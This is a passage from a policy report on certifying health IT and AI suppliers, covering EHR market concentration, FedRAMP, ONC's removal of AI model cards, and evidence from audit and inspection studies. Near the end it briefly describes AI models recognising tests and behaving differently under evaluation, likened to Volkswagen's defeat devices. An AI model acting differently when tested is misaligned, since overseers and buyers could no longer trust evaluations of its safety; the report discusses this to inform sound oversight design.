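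| In a hospital group / independent | 53% / 22% |

In *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals*, Yan, Apathy and Chen (2025) found a similar gap by local poverty. Between 2018 and 2023, clinical data from outside providers were available electronically at 50% of hospitals in the most deprived quarter of areas and at 70% elsewhere. Differences in hospital characteristics such as size, location and ownership accounted for about 60% of that gap.

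A small hospital can now close some of the gap by joining a larger hospital's Epic system through Community Connect. Seven small standalone hospitals did so in 2025. This arrangement saves them the cost of their own installation and increases Epic's market share.

### What authorisation costs an AI supplier

The nearest American equivalent for AI suppliers is FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services, including AI tools, for federal agencies. In its new rules, FedRAMP calls its approval a "certification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

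Agencies and suppliers gave GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimates of the cost of approval that ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and GAO found little data on actual costs. An approval that cost $1 million would equal two years of federal sales for a start-up that hopes to sell $500,000 a year, but less than one day of federal sales for a company that sells $500 million a year.

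Delays are also harder on small companies, which have less cash to survive them. Authorisation took over a year on average in 2024. GSA (2025), the agency that houses FedRAMP, says it has cut this to about five weeks, and FedRAMP had approved a record 114 services in the 2025 fiscal year by July. FedRAMP explains that a pilot for lower-risk services also dropped the need for an agency sponsor. This helps companies that have no government customer yet.

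Faster approval helps small suppliers only if approval is still evidence that a product is secure. A ProPublica investigation reported that FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff and others who worked for the programme said it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it had strengthened oversight.

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already make the most capable general AI models, and many smaller suppliers build their products on them. Even if three companies split the market for these models equally, its concentration index would be 3,333, higher than that of the hospital records market when counted by hospital. Certification costs are likely to matter most among the smaller suppliers, because few companies could afford to train such a model even if certification were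 free.

### What concentration does to safety

Vendor concentration can make care safer. Dix and colleagues compared pairs of hospitals before and after they began using the same vendor. Among patients referred from one to the other, readmissions within 60 days fell by about 0.3 percentage points from 3.9%, and charges for transferred patients fell by 4%. In their model, putting every hospital on Epic would achieve 61% of the benefit of perfect data exchange. They warn that a monopoly could also raise prices and weaken innovation, and suggest that a public minimum standard for exchange might bring the same gains without a monopoly.

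Fewer products are also easier to examine. A certifier that can do ten thorough evaluations a year could cover every leading AI model, but not the 165 EHR vendors in Murphy and colleagues' sample. This advantage is limited, though, because the same product can perform very differently once installed, as hospitals' Leapfrog scores showed. Companies that build on the same AI model can likewise give it different instructions, tools and permissions.

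The main danger of consolidation is that one flaw can affect the whole market. Suppose each product has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. With ten products that have equal market shares and fail independently, the average share of the market affected is 5%, and the chance that all ten fail together is negligible. With a single product, the average is still 5%, but there is a 5% chance that the whole market fails at once. That is worse if people rely on alternatives in an emergency, as when a hospital sends patients to a neighbouring hospital during a computer failure. Ten certified AI products may all depend on one underlying model, so the number of certified suppliers can overstate the variety in the market.

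A dominant supplier can also become too important to refuse. ProPublica investigated GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. Starting in 2020, FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail, but Microsoft never did. A former reviewer said two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed either. One of the firms, Kratos, told ProPublica that it stands by its official assessment.

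Agencies could use Microsoft's GCC High during FedRAMP's review, and it spread through the government and the defence industry for almost five years. In late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised it anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because so many agencies already depended on it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams.

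A small supplier with the same gaps in its paperwork would probably have failed, since nobody would have suffered much without it. A health payer would face the same problem today if ONC withdrew Epic's certificate. Hospitals with 57% of the country's beds would no longer meet the payment condition, and the payer would have to cut their money or waive its rule. An AI company whose model ran inside many agencies' systems would be similarly protected, even if a certifier had found a serious fault.

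## The rulebook over time: how certification drifted and AI model cards came and went

Medicare's payment condition requires hospitals to use software certified to ONC's criteria. When ONC rewrites those criteria, the payment condition changes too, even if CMS does not change its own rule. ONC has rewritten them often. The history in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), which ONC published under the name ASTP/ONC, lists 18 final or interim rules on certification and data sharing between January 2010 and August 2025, or about one every ten months. One of them required suppliers of certified software to disclose how their AI tools worked. ONC proposed to remove that requirement less than a year after it took effect.

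### Three kinds of drift

Certification drift is the growing gap between what people think a certificate shows and what it actually shows. The gap can open because the standard changes or stays the same when it should change, because the product changes after it is certified, or because the programme's purpose changes.

The standard drifted in 2014 because some suppliers were late with software that met ONC's new edition of its criteria, issued to match Stage 2 of meaningful use. That September, CMS and ONC let providers affected by the delays keep using software certified to the previous edition for that year. Two hospitals could therefore qualify in the same year with certified software built to standards written two years apart. Buyers could at least tell how old a standard was from the year in its edition's name until 2024, when ONC stopped naming its criteria by year.

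NextGen's records software is an example of product drift, because later versions kept the 2013 certificate without new tests. In October 2016 ONC gave itself the power to review certified products directly, order corrections and terminate certificates, but this helps only if ONC finds out that a product has become worse.

The programme's purpose changed most openly in October 2026. ONC wrote the original criteria so that certified software could perform the functions that hospitals and clinicians were paid to use. ONC's latest rule, the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, resets the programme's scope around FHIR, a common format that lets one software system request health data from another. The blogger healthapiguy, in *HTI-5*, described the proposed version as a continued retreat from the functional requirements of the meaningful use era. Better data exchange can make care safer, but a hospital that treats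 the certificate as general evidence of safe software is now relying on a programme whose main aim is data exchange.

Of the three, a change of purpose is probably the hardest for a payer to correct. A payer can ask which version of the standard a product met, or require a new test after an update. But if the standard-setter no longer aims at what the payer wants, the payer has to find another standard or write its own.

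### From outside tests to suppliers' declarations

The table lists the main changes to ONC's certification. HTI-1 and HTI-5 are two rules in ONC's series on health data, technology and interoperability.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | First full set of criteria, matched to Stage 1 |
| September 2012 | New edition, matched to Stage 2 |
| October 2015 | Third edition, aimed at data exchange and open to more kinds of software |
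| October 2016 | ONC can review certified products directly |
| September 2017 | Suppliers can declare their own conformity with 30 of 55 criteria |
| May 2020 | Common format for data access, and yearly real-world testing |
| January 2024 | HTI-1 adds disclosure and risk management for predictive tools |
| October 2026 | HTI-5 removes 14 of 60 criteria, along with the AI duties |

The 2017 change came four months after eClinicalWorks settled the case over its sixteen drug codes. ONC wanted testing laboratories to concentrate on data exchange, so it accepted a supplier's own declaration in place of a test for more than half of the criteria. It also stopped enforcing the requirement that certifiers check a random sample of certified products in use. Certifiers still had to follow up complaints, but a supplier now had less reason to expect a check if its customers noticed no problems.

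Self-declaration makes sense for functions that almost every product performs. By 2025, ASTP/ONC could point out that suppliers had shown for years, in some cases for over a decade, that their products met many of the criteria. But self-declaration put suppliers' own attestations inside a certificate, which is supposed to be an outside body's finding. A payer that requires "certified" software may not realise that the supplier alone has vouched for parts of it.

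Real-world testing was meant to check products after installation. Congress called for it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC's 2020 rule put it into effect. Each year a supplier had to publish a plan for testing its product where customers used it, and later the results. The duty mainly covered data exchange and left out warnings about dangerous drug orders, so it didn't address the gap between factory settings and hospital settings that Co and colleagues measured with Medi-Span. Suppliers also chose their own measures and ran their own tests.

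In June 2025 ONC announced that it would not enforce parts of the real-world testing duty, and in December it proposed to cut back the plans and results that suppliers had to submit. It could not easily abolish the duty, because Congress had made real-world testing a condition of certification. No statute protected the AI duties in this way, since ONC had created them by rule.

Successive rules did make certification more useful in one area. In 2015 ONC required certified software to let other programs request patient data, but did not specify a common format. Suppliers and standards groups then developed a shared method using FHIR, and the 2020 rule required suppliers to provide a FHIR-based version by the end of 2022. This supports the argument that a crude condition can build capacity that a later rule puts to better use. However, the account comes from ASTP/ONC itself, and the industry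 was already moving towards FHIR. The requirement also suited many app developers and patients, who would notice if the data did not arrive. Few safety practices have outside users who would notice an omission so quickly.

### What an AI model card contained

A model card is a structured description of an AI model's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits. ONC (2024) added model cards to certification through HTI-1, which revised the criterion for "decision support interventions", meaning software that advises on care. From January 2025, suppliers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools in their certified record systems, such as readmission risk scores and sepsis alerts.

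Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what the attributes covered. The table applies that summary to an invented sepsis tool.

| Subject | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who built and paid for the tool | The records supplier, from its own funds |
| Intended use and patients | Prompts nurses to reassess adults on general wards |
| Known risks and limits | Unsuitable for children; less accurate after surgery |
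| Training data | 400,000 admissions to six urban teaching hospitals |
| Validation | Tested by the supplier at one other hospital |
| Performance | Catches 70% of sepsis cases; one alert in six is correct |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Accuracy checked and model updated once a year |

A hospital could use this card to judge the tool before switching it on. If the hospital expects 300 sepsis cases a year, the tool should catch 210 and miss 90. It would also raise about 1,260 alerts, 1,050 of them false. A small rural hospital could see that the training data came from large urban hospitals and ask for a trial on its own patients.

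HTI-1 set no minimum for performance. A tool that missed 60% of sepsis cases could meet the requirement if its supplier reported that on the model card. Suppliers could also mark some items as unavailable, including the results of tests on outside data. The requirement therefore rewarded disclosure and left hospitals to decide whether a tool was good enough.

The rule also required suppliers to manage the risks of their predictive tools by looking for problems such as inaccurate or unfair predictions and taking steps to reduce them. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that suppliers also had to review these practices and the information on the cards regularly. Risk management was closer to an actual safety practice than the card was, and it resembled the security review that some clinicians in the inspector general's audit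 could not show they had done.

These duties applied to predictive tools "supplied as part of certified health IT", as the legal site LexBlog puts it. A hospital that built its own sepsis model, or bought one from a separate company, was not guaranteed a completed model card. Certification was an easy way to reach the large records suppliers, whose customers needed the certificate for Medicare, but it did not cover all medical AI.

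### The removal

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed removing both AI duties. It finalised the removal on 26 October 2026, with effect from 28 December. The duties will have lasted just under two years. For the second of those years, suppliers knew the duties would probably end, so a supplier with an incomplete card had little reason to improve it.

The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* lists multi-factor authentication, device encryption and usability-focused "safety-enhanced design" among the criteria to be removed. The final rule removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. Landi (2026) writes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had "significantly scaled back its approach", and Pennic reports that ONC kept basic requirements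 for privacy, security, usability and quality management.

ONC was therefore willing to change its plans, but not those for AI. The criteria it revised included the one for decision support, from which it removed model cards and risk management, as it had proposed.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software suppliers, welcomed several of the changes and ONC's decision to leave out some others. Suppliers evidently did not want every rule removed. They may have valued stable requirements, and an established company that already meets a criterion gains less from its removal than a newcomer does.

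Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for dropping the AI duties: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the agency had also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change. That policy could have led to the same decision even if clinicians had opened the cards more often, so the removal is not strong evidence that the cards had failed.

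### Who was supposed to read the cards

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Comments are a poor measure of general opinion, since people with strong views are more likely to write and one trade association can speak for many companies. But some commenters raised a serious objection to ONC's first reason, arguing that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety.

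If so, the share of clinicians who open a card is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a sepsis tool raises 20,000 alerts a year and clinicians open its card 40 times. A hospital's AI committee might open it only five times, while deciding whether to buy the tool, which wards should use it and how to monitor it. Those five readings could affect all 20,000 alerts. A better measure would be how often a card led a committee to reject a tool, restrict its use or ask for another test.

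ONC's reason is still a fair criticism of how HTI-1 delivered the information. According to Pennic, suppliers had to build and maintain screens that displayed the attributes inside the records software. A nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read about training data, and a committee could read the same facts in an ordinary document. ONC could have dropped the screens but required suppliers to publish the cards, which would have answered the complaint about clinicians and probably saved some of the cost.

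### What the savings estimate leaves out

ONC puts the savings from the whole of HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. Pennic gives the underlying figure as $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing forever. ONC discounted future savings at 7% a year, which makes an endless stream worth its annual amount divided by 0.07:

$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

This matches ONC's total apart from rounding. Divided among the about 5,000 hospitals in the original programme, the annual savings are at most $21,600 per hospital, and less if clinicians' practices share in them. Suppliers get the savings first, and hospitals benefit only if their software becomes cheaper or better.

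The estimated savings barely changed between the two versions of the rule. ASTP/ONC had expected to save $1.53 billion by removing 34 criteria, slightly less than it later expected from removing 14. Either the agency changed its cost estimates, or almost all of the savings came from changes it kept in the final rule. Those changes involved more than the AI duties, so the total does not show how much the model cards cost.

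The proposal also counted no costs from deregulation. ASTP/ONC did not expect removing criteria to change how suppliers' products worked, because certification was probably no longer the main reason for improvement in some areas. That is plausible for mature functions, since hospitals that enter most medication orders by computer, for example, are unlikely to go back to paper if a criterion is removed.

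It is much less plausible for a disclosure duty that had existed for one year. Suppliers save little if they keep producing complete cards, and if they stop, hospitals lose the information or have to get it themselves. If 5,000 hospitals each spent 100 more hours a year questioning suppliers, at $100 an hour, it would cost them $50 million a year, almost half of the rule's estimated annual savings. The hours are a guess, but a supplier can fill in one card for all its customers, and without it each customer may have to ask separately. Large hospital groups can require answers in their contracts, but a small hospital may lack both the bargaining power and anyone who knows what to ask.

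### Whether other regulators fill the gap

ONC's third reason depends on other rules requiring the same information. The FDA can demand evidence that a medical device is safe and effective, which is more than a model card did. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. For these tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the main remaining federal requirement.

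That rule has a narrower purpose. It requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the tools they use. A hospital could comply while using a sepsis alert that performs equally badly for every group. The duty falls on the hospital, which may need to know what data the supplier used before it can judge whether a tool is likely to discriminate. Removing the card takes away a source of information for meeting that duty, which remains in force.

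Model cards might also have helped investigators bring cases under the False Claims Act. A supplier that wrote "catches 70% of sepsis cases" on a card, knowing the true figure was 40%, would have put a false statement on record as part of a certified product. A court might still have found the statement too remote from the payment. Without a compulsory card, such a claim may appear only in a sales presentation, if at all.

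### What a disclosure duty can show about testing behaviour

ONC's complaint that clinicians rarely opened the cards applies to disclosure much more than to certification that tests behaviour. A card protects patients only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it, whereas a test with a pass mark can keep a dangerous tool off the market even if no hospital looks at the results. HTI-1 had no pass mark, so its short duration doesn't show whether such tests work.

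The objection about cost applies more strongly to behavioural tests than to model cards. Filling in a card mostly means collecting facts that a careful supplier should already have, while a behavioural test requires testing the tool on patients from several hospitals, and again after each update. A supplier would also have a stronger reason to game a test, because it could fail the test but could report poor performance on a card and still be certified.

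The two years also produced no clean comparison of safety with and without the cards, because hospitals were adopting AI quickly and the proposal to end the requirement came before most effects could appear. Researchers could still compare records suppliers' tools, which had to have cards, with similar tools that hospitals bought separately. They could check whether the tools with cards had more outside testing and whether hospitals restricted their use more sensibly. But the two groups would differ in other ways, as eligible and ineligible hospitals did under meaningful use.

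The clearest lesson is that payers who want suppliers to invest in testing need to make the condition hard to remove, by putting it in a statute or in multi-year contracts. A supplier that expects a duty to disappear within two years will probably spend as little as possible on meeting it. It may write a document for the certifier without building the monitoring system that would keep the document accurate. But a durable condition can also preserve a bad test, as with the sixteen drugs. Congress handled this reasonably well with real-world testing by fixing the duty in law and leaving the details to ONC, although ONC could then weaken them.

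The end of the duty on 28 December 2026 will be a better test of the certificate's effect than its introduction was. If suppliers keep their cards complete and up to date when no certifier requires them, either they find the cards useful or their customers insist on them. If the cards disappear or become outdated, the certificate was probably the main reason they existed. Suppliers with many small customers will be the most informative cases, because large hospital groups can write the same 31 attributes into their contracts.

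## Experiments on inspectors and contract conditions in other fields

Studies of inspectors and contractors in other fields provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than the hospital studies of meaningful use. The best is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories and then measured the factories' pollution.

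### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes, and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

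*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. One sign was that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. A payer could likewise compare the price of an AI certificate with the cost of the tests, since a certificate that sells for less probably doesn't involve all of them.

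The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants came under new rules and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
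| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without notice |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From 2010, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

The colleges usually repeated a reading within a couple of weeks, using the same methods at the same spot in the plant. In the second year, the half of auditors whose figures came closest to these repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

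Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old rules without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were between 75% and 100% of it. The plants had not cleaned up just enough to pass, so the auditors must have invented many of the figures.

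Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants met the limit, but only 56% did when re-checked. About 29 in every 100 readings were therefore falsely reported as compliant. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%, but auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. Their honesty apparently depended on who hired them and who checked their work, so the improvement did not require finding more honest auditors.

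### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution barely changed.

Even so, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Many plants were too far over the limit for a moderate improvement to bring them under it. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, is the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down the waste. It averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, against a limit of 30. A fall equal to the average for water pollutants would have left it at about 130, still more than four times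 the limit.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Plants seem to have responded more to the penalties they expected than to the law. A payer that gets honest reports but pays everyone anyway should therefore expect little change in behaviour.

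The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in 2010, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would attract business even with re-checks.

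Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator was unusually willing to punish plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once.

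### Inspectors who compete for customers

In New York State, car owners choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Most also do repairs, and a regular customer's repair work is worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

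Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Garages' pass rates were about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after adjustment for the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so this difference is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The difference was about three times as large for the first competitor. This fits the theory of certifier shopping, in which suppliers move to the most lenient certifier.

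Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. This suggests that the rise at other garages came from competition and not from other differences, such as neighbouring garages learning tricks from each other. New garages, which need customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

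The effect also depended on how easy the test was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take time on the road to complete. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and one on newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A payer that can't stop suppliers from choosing their certifier may still be able to limit the harm with a test that leaves less room for leniency.

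Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates and did not re-test the cars, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies they cite, of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, and even a garage with no rivals nearby wants its customers' repair work.

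New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But a garage that failed a car risked losing the owner as a customer, whereas an auditor under Gujarat's new rules lost nothing by reporting unfavourable results.

### Hospitals during inspection week

Even honest inspectors can get a misleading picture if people behave better during inspections. The Joint Commission, the largest private body that accredits American hospitals, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stays for about a week. Hospitals do not choose the week, so patients admitted then should be much like those admitted shortly before or after. Michael Barnett and colleagues at Harvard used this similarity in 2017 to measure how much care changes under observation.

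AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, summarises a study of Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Among about 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of nearly 1.5 million admitted in the three weeks on either side. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% in inspection weeks.

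Fewer patients died during hospital inspections, but the benefit disappeared when the inspectors left. Barnett told Fox News (*When hospital inspectors are in town fewer patients die study says*) that inspection week measures "the capacity of the hospital to mobilize the troops" rather than its normal quality, and that more than 98% of facilities pass.

The researchers could not tell what the hospitals did differently. Infection rates and other safety measures did not change, and a co-author, Anupam Jena, suggested that staff were simply more alert. The overall effect is also small and could be close to zero. If it is real, hospitals could prevent some deaths with their existing staff, but they do not keep up the effort all year. Unannounced visits prevent hospitals from preparing in advance, but staff can still see the inspectors once they arrive.

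### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

To receive Medicare money, a hospital must pass either an inspection by a private accreditor, which the hospital pays, or a review by a state agency. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014.

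| Outcome, after adjustment | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's thresholds, and they were in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission also did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

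This result is disappointing for accreditation, because accredited hospitals tend to have more money and should have looked better anyway. But inspectors visited both groups, so the study doesn't show that inspection is useless. The hospitals also differed greatly in size. About 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. If private accreditors were much more lenient than the state, the hospitals that paid their own accreditor might have done worse. They didn't do clearly worse, but their extra money could be hiding such an effect.

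Pellegrini (2019) replied that studies should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and reported that 135 of 170 published articles favoured accreditation or certification. A count like this gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that reported a benefit to patients' clinical outcomes and five that reported none. Some of the positive studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that did not. Well-run hospitals probably comply more closely and have fewer patient deaths with or without accreditation.

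Studies that follow hospitals through accreditation avoid some of this problem. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* took this approach and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may have risen, but the researchers could not establish why. Accreditation may help in some countries, but the evidence is too mixed for a payer to assume that an accredited organisation is safer.

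### Contract conditions that outlast the contract

A payment condition would be much better value if the practice it required continued after the payments stopped. The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from hiring by American federal contractors. Executive Order 11246 required contractors above a certain size to try to recruit qualified minority workers if they employed too few. Contractors had to write a plan and track their progress, and could lose the contract if they fell behind (American Economic Association, 2017).

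*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) estimates the effect of the affirmative action order from differences in when contractors' workplaces became covered and stopped being covered between 1978 and 2004. In the five years after a workplace was first covered, the black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace was no longer covered.

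Miller argues that this happened partly because the order led employers to improve how they screened applicants. This makes sense if better screening is expensive to set up but useful afterwards. For example, an employer that wants its money back within five years will not buy a screening method that costs 100 to introduce and then saves 10 a year. If a contract forces the purchase, the employer will keep the method when the contract ends, because it has already spent the 100 and still saves 10 a year.

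Other studies of the same order are less encouraging. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, describes a 2016 study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus that compared current contractors with all other firms. It found an increase of less than 0.1 points, which disappeared as soon as four years after a firm became a contractor. Miller responds that the comparison group included former contractors. If they were still hiring more black workers because of their old obligation, the comparison would hide the effect.

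That answer does not explain why *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, which used a method based on Miller's with data from 2000 to 2014, found no effect on hiring or employment for any minority group. Perhaps most large employers had already improved their screening by then, or enforcement had weakened. Miller's result is therefore good evidence that a temporary condition can have a lasting effect, but other temporary conditions may not have one.

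A policy that steers contracts to particular firms without changing how they work is probably less likely to have lasting effects. Some states favored minority-owned and women-owned businesses in public contracting and later banned the practice. After the bans, these contractors gradually shrank, according to *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?*. Similarly, an AI supplier that wins sales only because it holds a certificate may lose them when the requirement ends.

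Conditions can also affect firms that don't have to meet them. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their new public buildings to meet environmental standards. In these cities, more than in similar ones, private developers used LEED, a widely used green building certificate, and local building professionals trained in it. The public projects probably gave local suppliers a reason to learn skills that private customers could then buy.

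The cities did not adopt these policies at random, and places where people care about the environment might have seen more green building anyway, although Simcoe and Toffel used several methods to allow for this. LEED certification is also an imperfect measure of environmental performance, because a certified building can still waste energy. The study is therefore stronger evidence that public buying can spread a standard than that it can improve performance.

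### Which of these features carry over to software and AI

The Gujarat reform removed the auditors' reason to please the plants, and a payer could do the same for AI by assigning assessors and paying them from a central fund. Finding enough assessors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and any of them could sample wastewater at any plant, but an AI assessor may need months to understand a supplier's system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments save effort but give the two sides more time to become friendly.

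Software should be easier to re-check than factories, because a second assessor can test an exact copy of the product. But the re-check has to use new questions, unlike the retest that eClinicalWorks passed, and cover the product as customers have set it up.

Gujarat's colleges could also catch false reports because everyone agreed on how to measure a pollutant. Leapfrog's test of dangerous orders provides a similar measure for records software, and an assessor can count an AI tool's errors on cases with known answers. It is much harder to agree on how to measure whether an AI agent reports its own mistakes honestly. Without an agreed measure, a payer could not easily tell a lenient assessor from one who reasonably disagreed.

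AI differs most from the other cases in how its behaviour can change during a test. Hospital staff could improve only so much in an inspection week, because they had the same skills and equipment as the week before, but software has no such limit. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that could detect when a car was being tested and make it behave differently, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes. An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having designed it to, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Surprise visits would then help little unless the test also looked like ordinary work.

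Whether a safety practice continues after a contract ends probably depends on how much it costs to maintain. An AI supplier that has built an automatic system for testing each new version might keep using it, since the system also finds faults that would annoy customers. Paying people to review an AI agent's decisions costs the same every month, so a customer that does it only because it is paid to will probably stop when the payments end.

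## How public buyers and payers treat AI now

Public buyers in the United States mostly ask AI suppliers to describe their products and promise to follow certain rules. They seldom require an outside body to test how a product behaves. In October 2026 federal agencies gained a stronger tool, a contract clause that lets them run their own tests on a supplier's language model. But buyers choose what to test and demand, and in a dispute earlier that year the Pentagon used its buying power against a supplier's safeguards.

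### The form that local governments use

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, publishes a form called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open questions for suppliers about what their product does, which data trained it, how well it performs and how they oversee it. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies have used the form. Suppliers must now complete it as a first step towards joining the coalition or selling to its members, which makes it a mild eligibility rule. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete, not that they are accurate.

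In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each form separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, then settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 means the supplier disclosed almost nothing relevant, and a 2 means it gave partial information. To get a 3 for performance, a supplier had to report its results, how it tested, who did the testing and when it would test again.

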